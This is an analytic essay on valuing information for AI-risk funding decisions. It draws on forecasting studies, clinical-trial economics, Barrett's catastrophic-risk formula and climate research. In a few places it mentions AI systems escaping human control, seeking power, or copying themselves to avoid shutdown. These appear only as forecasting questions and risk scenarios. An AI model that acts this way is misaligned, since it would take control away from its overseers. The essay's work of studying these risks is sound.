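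The model also has limits that Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Some problems have no solution. Others have a known, unavoidable expense, such as building a test environment before the first experiment, and spending less than that achieves nothing. He also assumes that other funders won't respond to what one funder does, although early work can attract or displace other funding.

### The net value of a study

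The net value of a study is its EVSI minus the value lost by paying for the study and waiting for its results. For a funder with a fixed budget, that loss is the risk reduction it gives up by making smaller and later grants.

Suppose the 80% study costs $3 million, takes a year, and has a 25% chance of producing no usable result, for example because the team can't hire or a developer withdraws access to its models. The Future of Life Institute's interview with Cotton-Barratt raises another possibility, that advanced AI will run on a different architecture from the one researchers have been studying. The 25% chance of no usable result lowers the EVSI from 0.88 to 0.66 basis points. Spending $3 million on the study subtracts 0.21. If grants made a year late do 5% less good, the delay subtracts another 0.34, more than the spending does. The net value is about 0.11 basis points, and it would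 be negative if the loss from a year's delay exceeded about 6.5%.

The funder might try to avoid the delay by giving $50 million to technical research now and holding back only the rest. That halves the loss from waiting, but it also halves the money the funder can redirect after seeing the result, while the study still costs $3 million. The net value falls to about minus 0.05 basis points, so the funder would do better to skip the study. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* makes a similar adjustment for medical trials by counting the benefit that patients outside the trial get from existing treatments while it runs.

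### How health economists price a trial

Health economists use these calculations to decide whether another clinical trial is worth paying for. They value health in money so that they can compare treatments and research on the same scale. Health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) reports that England's health service typically considers a treatment cost-effective if it delivers a QALY for less than £20,000 to £30,000. It also reports that value-of-information methods have become more common in British health assessments.

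Surgeons disagreed about whether women should have an invasive bladder test before an operation for incontinence. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* (Homer, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot trial at seven British units that randomly assigned 222 women to have the test or go without. Only 74% of the tested women went on to have surgery, against 94% of the others, and the tested women's care cost £138 less on average over six months. The effect on health was unclear. After adjustment, one questionnaire showed a gain of 0.004 QALYs from testing and another showed a loss of 0.004, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

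Homer and colleagues then asked whether a larger trial would be worth running. They estimated its EVSI at £30 million. The trial would cost £1.8 million, and waiting for its result before changing practice would cost another £8.9 million. That left a net gain of about £19 million. The best size was 91 women in each arm, which came to 404 in total after allowing for the many who wouldn't complete the questionnaires.

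The £19 million is less certain than it looks. When Homer and colleagues used the other questionnaire, the best current choice switched to not testing and the EVSI doubled to £61 million. The main estimate may also have left out the £138 saving, because its net benefit from testing of £160 per woman equals the value of the unadjusted health gain alone (0.008 QALYs at £20,000 each). If so, testing was already a clearer choice than the estimate implies, and the larger trial was worth less. However, both versions favour more research, and the net gain would remain positive despite a large error.

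The size of the patient population matters as much in medicine as the size of the budget does for our funder. Flight and colleagues suggest multiplying the benefit per patient by the number of new cases a year and by the number of years the decision will stand. They recommend enlarging a trial until the expected benefit of adding one more patient no longer exceeds the cost. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* put that point at 780 patients per arm for a trial comparing pharmacist prescribing with usual care, with a QALY valued at £20,000. At £30,000, the number fell to 690. Placing a higher value on health doesn't always justify a bigger trial, because it can also make one treatment the clearer choice or increase the losses from waiting.

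A health economist can estimate how accurate a trial will be from its size and from how much patients varied in the pilot. A funder can't estimate the accuracy of a study on whether alignment is tractable in this way, because that is a single question with no sample of similar cases to support a figure like 80%. The funder can instead calculate how accurate the study must be to break even. If the study costs $3 million, delay causes a 5% loss, and there is a 25% chance of no usable result, the required accuracy is about 77%. The funder can then ask people who know the methods whether they would bet on the study reaching it.

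## Changing beliefs and changing decisions

Forecasters also estimate the "value of information" of questions about AI, but they often mean something else by it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful to policymakers, scores a question by how far a forecaster expects its answer to move a probability. Belief-shift measures like this one leave out options and payoffs, so a question can score well even if its answer would change nobody's decision.

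### How the score works

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, set out the Institute's version. U is the outcome that matters in the end, which in their study is AI causing human extinction by 2100. C is an earlier event that might act as a warning. The forecaster estimates the probability of U, the probability of C, and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C doesn't happen follows from these. The score is

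P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the probability of a yes-or-no event moves from q to p, it equals

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is highest when the answer would settle U completely. That maximum is the entropy of U, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which Whitmeyer also used to measure uncertainty. Dividing the score by this maximum gives a percentage, which makes forecasters with very different starting points easier to compare. Without this step, someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million will always have tiny scores, because they can't expect more than a one in a thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 0.1%.

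One forecaster in the study put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing, and said the extinction risk would rise to 10% if that happened.

1. This scenario accounts for half of the forecaster's total risk, since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%. If it doesn't happen, the risk therefore falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%.
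2. The rise to 10% has a divergence of 0.367, and the fall to 0.05% has one of 0.00015.
3. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020.
4. The entropy of a 0.1% risk is 0.0079, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

The Institute measures disagreements in a similar way. Let D be the distance between two people's current probabilities of U, measured by the same divergence in both directions because nobody knows which of them is right. The "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should reduce that distance:

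D − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

Here P(C) is a compromise between the two people's estimates. Dividing the result by D gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove. This share can be negative because some answers would increase the disagreement.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the belief-shift score as the expected gain in a forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This makes it a value of information in the ordinary sense for one decision, which is what probability to report when rewarded by log score. Any change in the forecaster's belief changes the best probability to report. By contrast, the 60% accurate study from the previous section could never change our funder's grant, yet it would score 2.9% of the maximum on whether alignment is hard.

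### The conditional-trees study

To find high-scoring questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions). In interviews of about an hour, they asked each person which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would most change their estimate of extinction risk. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. A team of writers then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

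Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, then roughly 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. They later rated popular AI questions from the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold in the same way. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would occur about one time in forty if the two groups were equal). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

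The platform questions were easy to beat because people choose them out of interest, and nobody had tried to make them informative about extinction. The best question from the interviews scored only 6.34% of the maximum, so its answer would leave the average superforecaster with about 94% of their uncertainty.

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a random selection of the shortlist. These are some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum:

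| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or housing, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that small groups could soon make extinction-level pathogens, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
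| AI matches human intelligence, by 2040 (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Nobody has built an aligned general AI, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The experts expected to learn most from whether alignment succeeds, while the superforecasters were more interested in whether AI does visible harm. A funder using these scores to choose which questions to study would first have to decide whose beliefs to change.

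The averages depend heavily on individual forecasters. The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.55% average for the second event, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. One person also accounts for much of the top score. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and the quick first round poorly predicted what the experts would value. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half as a check, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

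People may also be unable to say in advance how an event would change their minds. Some forecasters' initial answers implied that extinction and the warning event were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. All but two of the events in the study would have raised the average superforecaster's estimate by less than that.

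The work was time-consuming, and experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for especially valuable topics with plenty of research money, and suggest that language models might do some of the work. There is some evidence that they could. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a small 2023 contest in which people rated questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, as more informative on average than questions that other people had written. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute suggesting that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. Neither result shows that a model can judge how an event in 2030 should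 change the probability of extinction by 2100, and nobody can check such judgments yet.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. According to its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

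At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many of the people who had changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

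The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might narrow the gap. One of the best would narrow it by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. Another strong candidate was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them, while the worried group would relax a little after years of progress without one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered much less than public debate might suggest.

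The Institute argues that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because if one existed, people would already disagree less. An exception is when two people agree that an experiment would settle the matter but expect opposite results, since they can disagree completely until they see the result and then agree completely. The participants didn't find many disagreements like that, and much of their disagreement was about the longer run. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

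This is discouraging for a funder that wants to persuade the whole field. It should matter less to a funder that only needs to decide on its own next grant, since that funder may be close to changing its mind even if the two camps are not.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

A belief-shift score depends on the forecaster's own estimate of how likely the warning event is, so forecasters who underestimate AI progress will also misjudge how much they will learn. If the event in the worked example were really 5% likely instead of 0.5%, the expected shift would be about nine times as large as the forecaster calculated.

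Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checks forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

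The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the set had only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks from the percentages.

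The panel's next forecast on a similar question had a similar result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

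Beliefs about the longer term have moved somewhat after results like these, though less than one might expect. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast AI's impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on a ten-level scale. The average rise was 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

The results also do not show whose view of the long-term risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

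The wording of a survey question can change what the resulting numbers mean. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario for AI progress, but the panel's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), presented their answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The Institute revised the report after readers complained.

### When beliefs and decisions come apart

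Suppose our funder puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is an even chance that AI can do most human work by 2035. The funder would put the probability of catastrophe at 19% if AI can do this, and at 1% if it can't. This question scores 17% of the maximum, far above the superforecasters' average for any question they rated. But suppose $100 million of technical research would remove a hundredth of whatever risk there is, and the same amount of governance work would remove three-quarters as much. If AI can do most human work by 2035, technical research cuts risk by 19 basis points and governance work by about 14. If it can't, the cuts are 1 and 0.75 basis points. The funder should choose technical research in both cases, so learning the answer has no value for this decision.

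The same answer could be very valuable to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because AI safety grants would do 19 times as much good in one case as in the other.

Now suppose the funder is confident that the risk is 10% but doesn't know where it comes from. There is an even chance that most of it comes from AI systems escaping human control, and an even chance that most of it comes from people misusing systems that work as intended. Technical research would cut risk by 10 basis points in the first case and 2 in the second, while governance work would cut it by 3 in the first and 8 in the second. Without knowing the source, the funder should slightly prefer technical research, which has an expected cut of 6 basis points, compared with 5.5 for governance work. Knowing the source would let the funder choose the better option in either case, raising the expected cut to 9. Perfect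 information is therefore worth 3 basis points, or up to $33 million from a fixed budget of $100 million. The belief-shift score is zero because the probability of catastrophe is 10% whatever the answer, so an organisation that screened research questions by this score would reject the one this funder most needs answered.

Changing the outcome U in the formula to "technical research is the better grant" would help a little, because the second question would then score 100%. But it would score the same if the two grants differed by only a hundredth of a basis point, because the measure doesn't include how much is at stake.

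The score also doesn't show whether an event raises or lowers the risk, or why. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional-trees study was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had shut people out of public life as if they hadn't. The commenter expected such a scare to prompt leaders to act. In reply, the Institute pointed to its other project, where the worried participants said that a series of disasters killing large numbers of people would make them less worried, mostly because it would prompt leaders to act. Two events can have equal scores even if one calls for emergency measures and the other for letting existing reforms run their course. The interviewers also didn't ask whether the events would cause extinction or merely be a sign of it, so a high score is no reason to think that preventing an event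 would make anyone safer.

Belief-shift measures have some practical advantages. Our funder needed a payoff for every option in every state to calculate EVPI, and nobody has measured any of those payoffs. A belief-shift score needs three probabilities, which a forecaster can produce in 20 minutes. It also doesn't require anyone to know now what the options will be in 2030. That matters most when many people might use the same answer. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey that asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Developers, campaigners and investors could all use a good forecast of that, though they wouldn't agree on a single table of payoffs.

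The scores can also help people see where they differ. Molly suggests asking two people to put their own probabilities on each other's trees of events, to find out whether they disagree about how likely the events are or about what would follow from them. Her method counts inconsistent answers as a sign that a question is informative, which makes sense for helping somebody think but less sense for pricing research. A forecaster who first says 10%, and then says 13% whether or not the event happens, would give a positive score to a question whose answer makes no difference to the forecast.

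A funder could reasonably use belief-shift scores to find questions it hadn't thought of, then ask which grant each answer would change and at what probability. It should also add questions about what works, because these scores will tend to miss them.

### Paying for changed minds

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its mind about when AGI would arrive. FTX collapsed that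 November, before the deadline for entries, and the fund never awarded the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six essays. Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. One argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon, and the other argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI will suddenly become both far more capable and misaligned. Most of the winners gave reasons to expect lower risk or slower progress. The judges could reward an essay that clarified an idea without changing anyone's probability estimates, and they said when announcing the results that they didn't agree with every winner's conclusions.

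The Future Fund's offer is better evidence of the value of information, because it tied the money to a change in belief and the fund said it expected such a change to affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The top prize of $1.5 million was therefore less than 1% of the money at stake. By comparison, our funder could justify paying 24% of its budget to learn for certain whether alignment is tractable. But a sensible buyer offers no more than it needs to attract good entries, so the $1.5 million is better read as a rough minimum for what the fund thought such a change was worth. The prize's expected cost was lower still, because a fund that starts at 15% can't consistently expect more than a one in five chance of ever being persuaded above 75%.

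The prices didn't match the size of the shift in belief either. The fund offered the same amount for a shift from 15% to 75% as for one from 15% to 3%, though the first is about 11 times as large by Kullback-Leibler divergence. That makes sense if the fund was thinking about its grants, since a fall to 3% might have led it to leave AI for other causes, and a rise to 75% might have led it to put nearly everything into AI.

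Neither contest could show whether a winning argument was true. A persuasive but mistaken argument would have earned as much as a correct one, and might have led the fund to move its money in the wrong direction. The Open Philanthropy contest is even weaker evidence of value, because Open Philanthropy promised to pay for the best essays whether or not they changed any grants.

A funder could come closer to valuing changes in decisions by publishing the probability at which it would switch grants. Our funder would move its $100 million to governance work if it thought alignment was more than 54.5% likely to be hard. An argument that raised this probability from 40% to 73% would improve its expected choice by 2 basis points. An argument that lowered it from 40% to 5% would change the funder's belief more by the Institute's measure, but would not move the grant.

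## Published calculations for other global risks

Researchers who study asteroids, nuclear war and climate change have published value-of-information estimates in monetary terms. Barrett's 2017 paper, where he derived the formula behind the $31 million ceiling, is the closest to our funder's problem.

Barrett asked how much a funder could spend on studying global catastrophic risks, before spending money to reduce them, and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as it would without the research. The usual method converts lives into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government uses to value small reductions in the risk of death. He avoided it because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, and the amount worth paying for research would vary just as widely.

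### Barrett's formula

Barrett calls his measure the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information, or CEEVPI:

CEEVPI = E[cᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − pᵃ)/(p₀ᵇ − pᵇ) − cᵃ]

The superscripts b and a stand for before and after the research. Here c is the cost of the option the funder would choose, p is the yearly probability of a global catastrophe with that option in place, and p₀ is the yearly probability if the funder does nothing new. The fraction is the reduction in risk from the option chosen after the research, divided by the reduction from the option chosen before it.

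The derivation starts from the most the funder should pay for the research, w. At that price, it gets the same risk reduction per dollar with the research as without it:

(p₀ᵇ − pᵇ)/cᵇ = (p₀ᵃ − pᵃ)/(cᵃ + w)

Solving for w gives the formula. Our funder's expected cut in risk is 8.4 basis points if it knows the truth and 6.4 if it doesn't, so w is 100 × 8.4/6.4 − 100, or about $31 million, as before.

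This works only if the funder averages the cuts in risk before dividing them. Barrett's appendix averages first but then moves the averaging outside the formula, on the grounds that every step is linear. Division by an uncertain quantity isn't linear, so moving the averaging can change the result a lot. Suppose our funder applies the formula to each state and then averages the results. If alignment is tractable, it makes the same grant either way and the research is worth nothing. If alignment is hard, governance work cuts risk by 6 basis points and technical research by 1, so the formula gives 100 × 6/1 − 100, or $500 million. With a 40% chance of the hard case, the average is $200 million.

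The answer can't be worth $200 million, because a funder that paid that much for it and then spent $100 million on the grant would cut risk by 2.8 basis points per $100 million, less than half of what it could get by skipping the research. The appropriate figure is $31 million.

### Asteroid tracking or food for everyone

Barrett illustrates the method with a choice between two ways to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The first is to track asteroids and redirect any that threaten Earth. He estimates this would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The second is to stockpile a year's food for 7 billion people at 70 cents a day each, which comes to about $1.8 trillion. Tracking helps only against bright asteroids that astronomers can see coming. Stockpiles would also help people survive an impact by a dark comet, or the crop failures after a nuclear war.

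| Cause of catastrophe | Assumed probability per year | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bright asteroids not yet found | About 1 in 2 million, give or take a factor of two | Telescope surveys |
| Dark comets | From zero to 1 in 75,000, give or take a factor of two | Astronomers' estimates, partly from craters |
| Nuclear war | From zero to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | A loose reading of earlier studies |

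He assumed that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of any risk it addresses, with all values in that range equally likely. He then drew 10,000 random sets of values from these ranges and calculated which measure reduced risk more per dollar in each. He ran the comparison once with nuclear war included and once without it. The risk reduction figures below are the decrease in the yearly probability of catastrophe per $1 billion spent, in chances per 100 million.

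| | Tracking | Stockpiles | Draws in which stockpiles win | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war in scope | 4 | 10 | 80% | $2 billion |
| Nuclear war left out | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1% | $400 million |

Tracking with telescopes is the preferred option by a wide margin when only threats from space are counted, but adding nuclear war makes grain stockpiles the preferred option. Nuclear war is, on average, more than 40 times as likely in this model as asteroid and comet impacts combined, and counting it multiplies the benefit of stockpiles without adding to the benefit of tracking.

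The scope of the analysis also affects how likely the research is to change the funder's choice. If nuclear war is excluded, tracking is about 20 times as cost-effective as stockpiling, and almost nothing the funder could learn would close that gap. If nuclear war is included, the gap is smaller and the main input could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, so perfect information would change the choice one time in five.

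A 200-fold increase in the chance of changing the decision raises the value only fivefold because the purchases differ so much in size. Without nuclear war, stockpiles are the better choice in only about ten of the 10,000 draws, but each of those draws moves the funder from a $7.5 billion programme to a $1.8 trillion one and adds hundreds of billions of dollars to the sum being averaged. The $400 million average comes entirely from those draws.

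Neither total is a reliable basis for a research budget. A rough reconstruction from Barrett's inputs reproduces them only if the averaging is done last, the method that produced the $200 million figure for our funder. If the averaging is done first, the value with nuclear war in scope rises to well over $100 billion, because the research has a one-in-five chance of stopping the funder from spending $1.8 trillion on the worse option. The value without nuclear war becomes negative. Free information can't have negative value to a funder that chooses well, so the fault must lie in the rule that the funder always buys the option with the best ratio of benefit to cost, however much it costs. The effect of scope on which option looks better is more reliable, because it appears in the cost-effectiveness figures, before the value of the research is calculated.

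The $1.8 trillion used in the model may also overstate the stockpile's cost. Barrett points out that people could eat the food before it expired, so it would keep most of its value. If the net cost were a twentieth of that figure, stockpiles would roughly match tracking even with nuclear war left out.

Barrett presents the example as notional and is open about what it leaves out:

- The risks are independent, so an asteroid impact never sets off a nuclear war.
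- An event either counts as a global catastrophe or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- The yearly probabilities stay the same over time.
- The funder has no budget limit.
- One decision-maker controls all the money.

He acknowledges that the last of these assumptions is false. In practice, organisations as different as NASA, the Open Philanthropy Project and Walmart make the decisions, each with a limited budget and other priorities. For AI, the assumption of constant probabilities may fit worst, because the systems that create the risk change every few months.

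Treating risks as independent can mislead even when one disaster can't cause another. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes a hypothetical society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change while still deciding whether to build an asteroid defence. Because its background risk is now lower, the society should be somewhat more willing to take other risks, so the asteroid defence is worth less to it even though the asteroid threat hasn't changed.

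Barrett's two options also combine direct risk reduction with information gathering. Asteroid tracking mainly provides information, and Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, values detection programmes by the expected value of their results. Research into whether to fund tracking is therefore research into whether to buy information, much like a study of whether AI evaluations deserve more money.

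### Trillions for climate science

Estimates for climate research are far larger. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) describes a study by Chris Hope of the transient climate response, which is how much the world warms over 70 years if the concentration of carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. The traditional range is 1 to 2.8°C. Hope estimated that halving this range would be worth $10.3 trillion if done in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if done in time to adjust them by 2030.

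The $10.3 trillion figure assumes that governments everywhere would adjust their emissions to match what was learned about the climate response, and Hope acknowledges that the value disappears if they don't. *How deep should the deep cuts be?* (Hope, 2009), which used an earlier version of his model, defined the best emissions policy as the one with the lowest average total of climate damage, adaptation costs and the cost of cutting emissions. Better knowledge of the climate response would change that policy by changing the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* reports that in Hope's model the harm falls from about $100 a tonne to $80 if the response is 1.4°C instead of 1.8°C.

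Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated that learning the truth one year sooner is worth $1 billion to $2 billion. They also modelled the choice of how far to cut emissions, but they considered every uncertainty in their model instead of just one. Their figure is thousands of times smaller than Hope's, mostly because Hope gives the gain from learning at all. Hope's estimate falls by $0.6 trillion when the answer comes ten years later, or about $60 billion a year, which is still 30 to 60 times Nordhaus and Popp's figure. Older prices and a smaller world economy would explain some of the remaining difference, and different assumptions about damage and discounting probably explain much of the rest.

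The choice of discount rate alone can change the estimated value of information more than fifteenfold. *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) valued a proposed satellite that would measure warming more accurately than existing ones. In the paper's model, the world carries on as usual until satellite measurements show with 95% confidence that the planet is warming by at least 0.2°C a decade, and then it picks the best of four emissions paths. Reaching that confidence sooner with the new satellite is worth $16.7 trillion if the future is discounted at 2.5% a year, $9 trillion at 3% and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Better measurements of warming can't settle which rate is right, because that is partly a judgment about how much people today owe to later generations.

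The value of information also depends on which options are available, as it did for Barrett. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates the value of knowing exactly how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. That value is about $18 trillion if the world can only cut emissions and remove carbon from the air. It falls to about $6 trillion if the world can also reflect sunlight back into space, because a fast remedy reduces the cost of having guessed wrong. In Barrett's calculation, adding a risk raised the value of information, so an estimate made before anyone has listed the realistic options could be too high or too low.

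Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling* describes another study by Hope, which valued better information about a component of climate sensitivity at about $590 billion worldwide, a seventeenth of his figure for the transient climate response. The British Met Office used that study in its business case for a £97 million supercomputer. The computer would only raise the chance of getting the information sooner, and Britain would receive only part of the benefit. Britain's expected gain from this use was therefore just under £1 billion, which was a much better guide than the global figure to whether it should buy the computer.

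Most of these climate estimates reach trillions of dollars because each assumes that one decision-maker sets emissions for the whole world and acts on the science. Harding and colleagues say that no such decision-maker exists. An AI estimate would also reach trillions if it assumed that all developers and governments would change their plans after reading a study, but our funder controls $100 million.

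### From measured risks to judged ones

Asteroid and climate researchers study physical quantities. Surveys have found most of the large bright asteroids, and Barrett notes that later infrared surveys often lowered the estimated risk from both bright and dark objects. Cooke and colleagues can calculate how quickly a satellite would narrow the uncertainty about warming, so they can estimate how informative the study will be before anyone funds it. AI risk researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count and no physical constant they can use to determine how hard alignment is, so their probabilities come from people's judgment.

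Those judgments differ a lot. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* lists forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and domain experts gave 3%. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters'. A funder choosing only between AI grants may not have to settle this disagreement, since multiplying every payoff in our table by eight, roughly the ratio between the two 2100 forecasts, does not change the $24 million ceiling. But a funder choosing between work on AI and work on nuclear war does have to settle it, because the same list puts nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, which makes extinction from AI either five or 40 times as likely.

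The lack of measurement is extreme for AI, but the older models also rest on less measurement than they seem to. The most influential number in Barrett's example is the probability of nuclear war, which he chose loosely from the literature, and the 10% to 90% range for how well each measure works is a guess. Nordhaus and Popp attributed 75% of the value of better knowledge to knowing more about the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions, which depend on economic forecasts as much as on physics. In *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 model*, Hope (2011) found that two of the main influences on his results were the transient climate response and how much less people value welfare simply because it comes later.

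The dollar totals therefore don't apply to AI, but the method might. Barrett recommends starting with rough ranges for every risk and every option, even if the ranges are poor, and then using value-of-information calculations to decide which numbers to work on further. He thinks that a simple threshold for catastrophe may be a poor fit for risks from superintelligent AI, but that fault trees, which map the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster, could still help. On this view, the inputs only need to be accurate enough to show which questions matter more than others.

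In our example, every number behind the funder's values for the alignment question (2.0 basis points) and the coordination question (0.9) is a judgment. But the coordination question cannot be worth more than the alignment question, whatever probabilities the funder uses, because the answer on alignment already settles which grant is better. Yampolskiy and LeCun could both accept that ranking if they accepted the payoffs.

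The example's weak point is its payoffs, such as the assumption that governance work cuts risk by 7 basis points if alignment is tractable and states can coordinate. If the true figure were above about 10.7, learning about coordination would be worth more than learning about alignment. At 12, it would be worth 2.4 basis points. Leaning towards pessimism wouldn't protect the funder from an error here, since Harding and colleagues found that ruling out a useful technology too early can do roughly as much harm as trusting it too much. The funder should ask people who have negotiated international agreements whether 7 or 12 is closer before paying anyone to refine the probability that alignment is hard.

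## The value of answers in a cost-benefit model of AI risk

Our funder divides a fixed sum between grants. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks instead how much of its income a country should give up to make extinction by AI less likely. His model doesn't include paying for studies, but it specifies how much the country should spend at each level of risk, so we can use it to calculate what an answer is worth.

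Jones's model starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will give up for small changes in risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

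### Consumption against survival

Jones treats the country as one typical person who has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. Extinction either happens at the end of a period of several years or never happens. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the enjoyment from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life after the period and β discounts it to the present. The best x satisfies the first-order condition

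u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the enjoyment lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the expected future life that the dollar buys. If the left side is larger even at x = 0, the country should spend nothing.

The risk function is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

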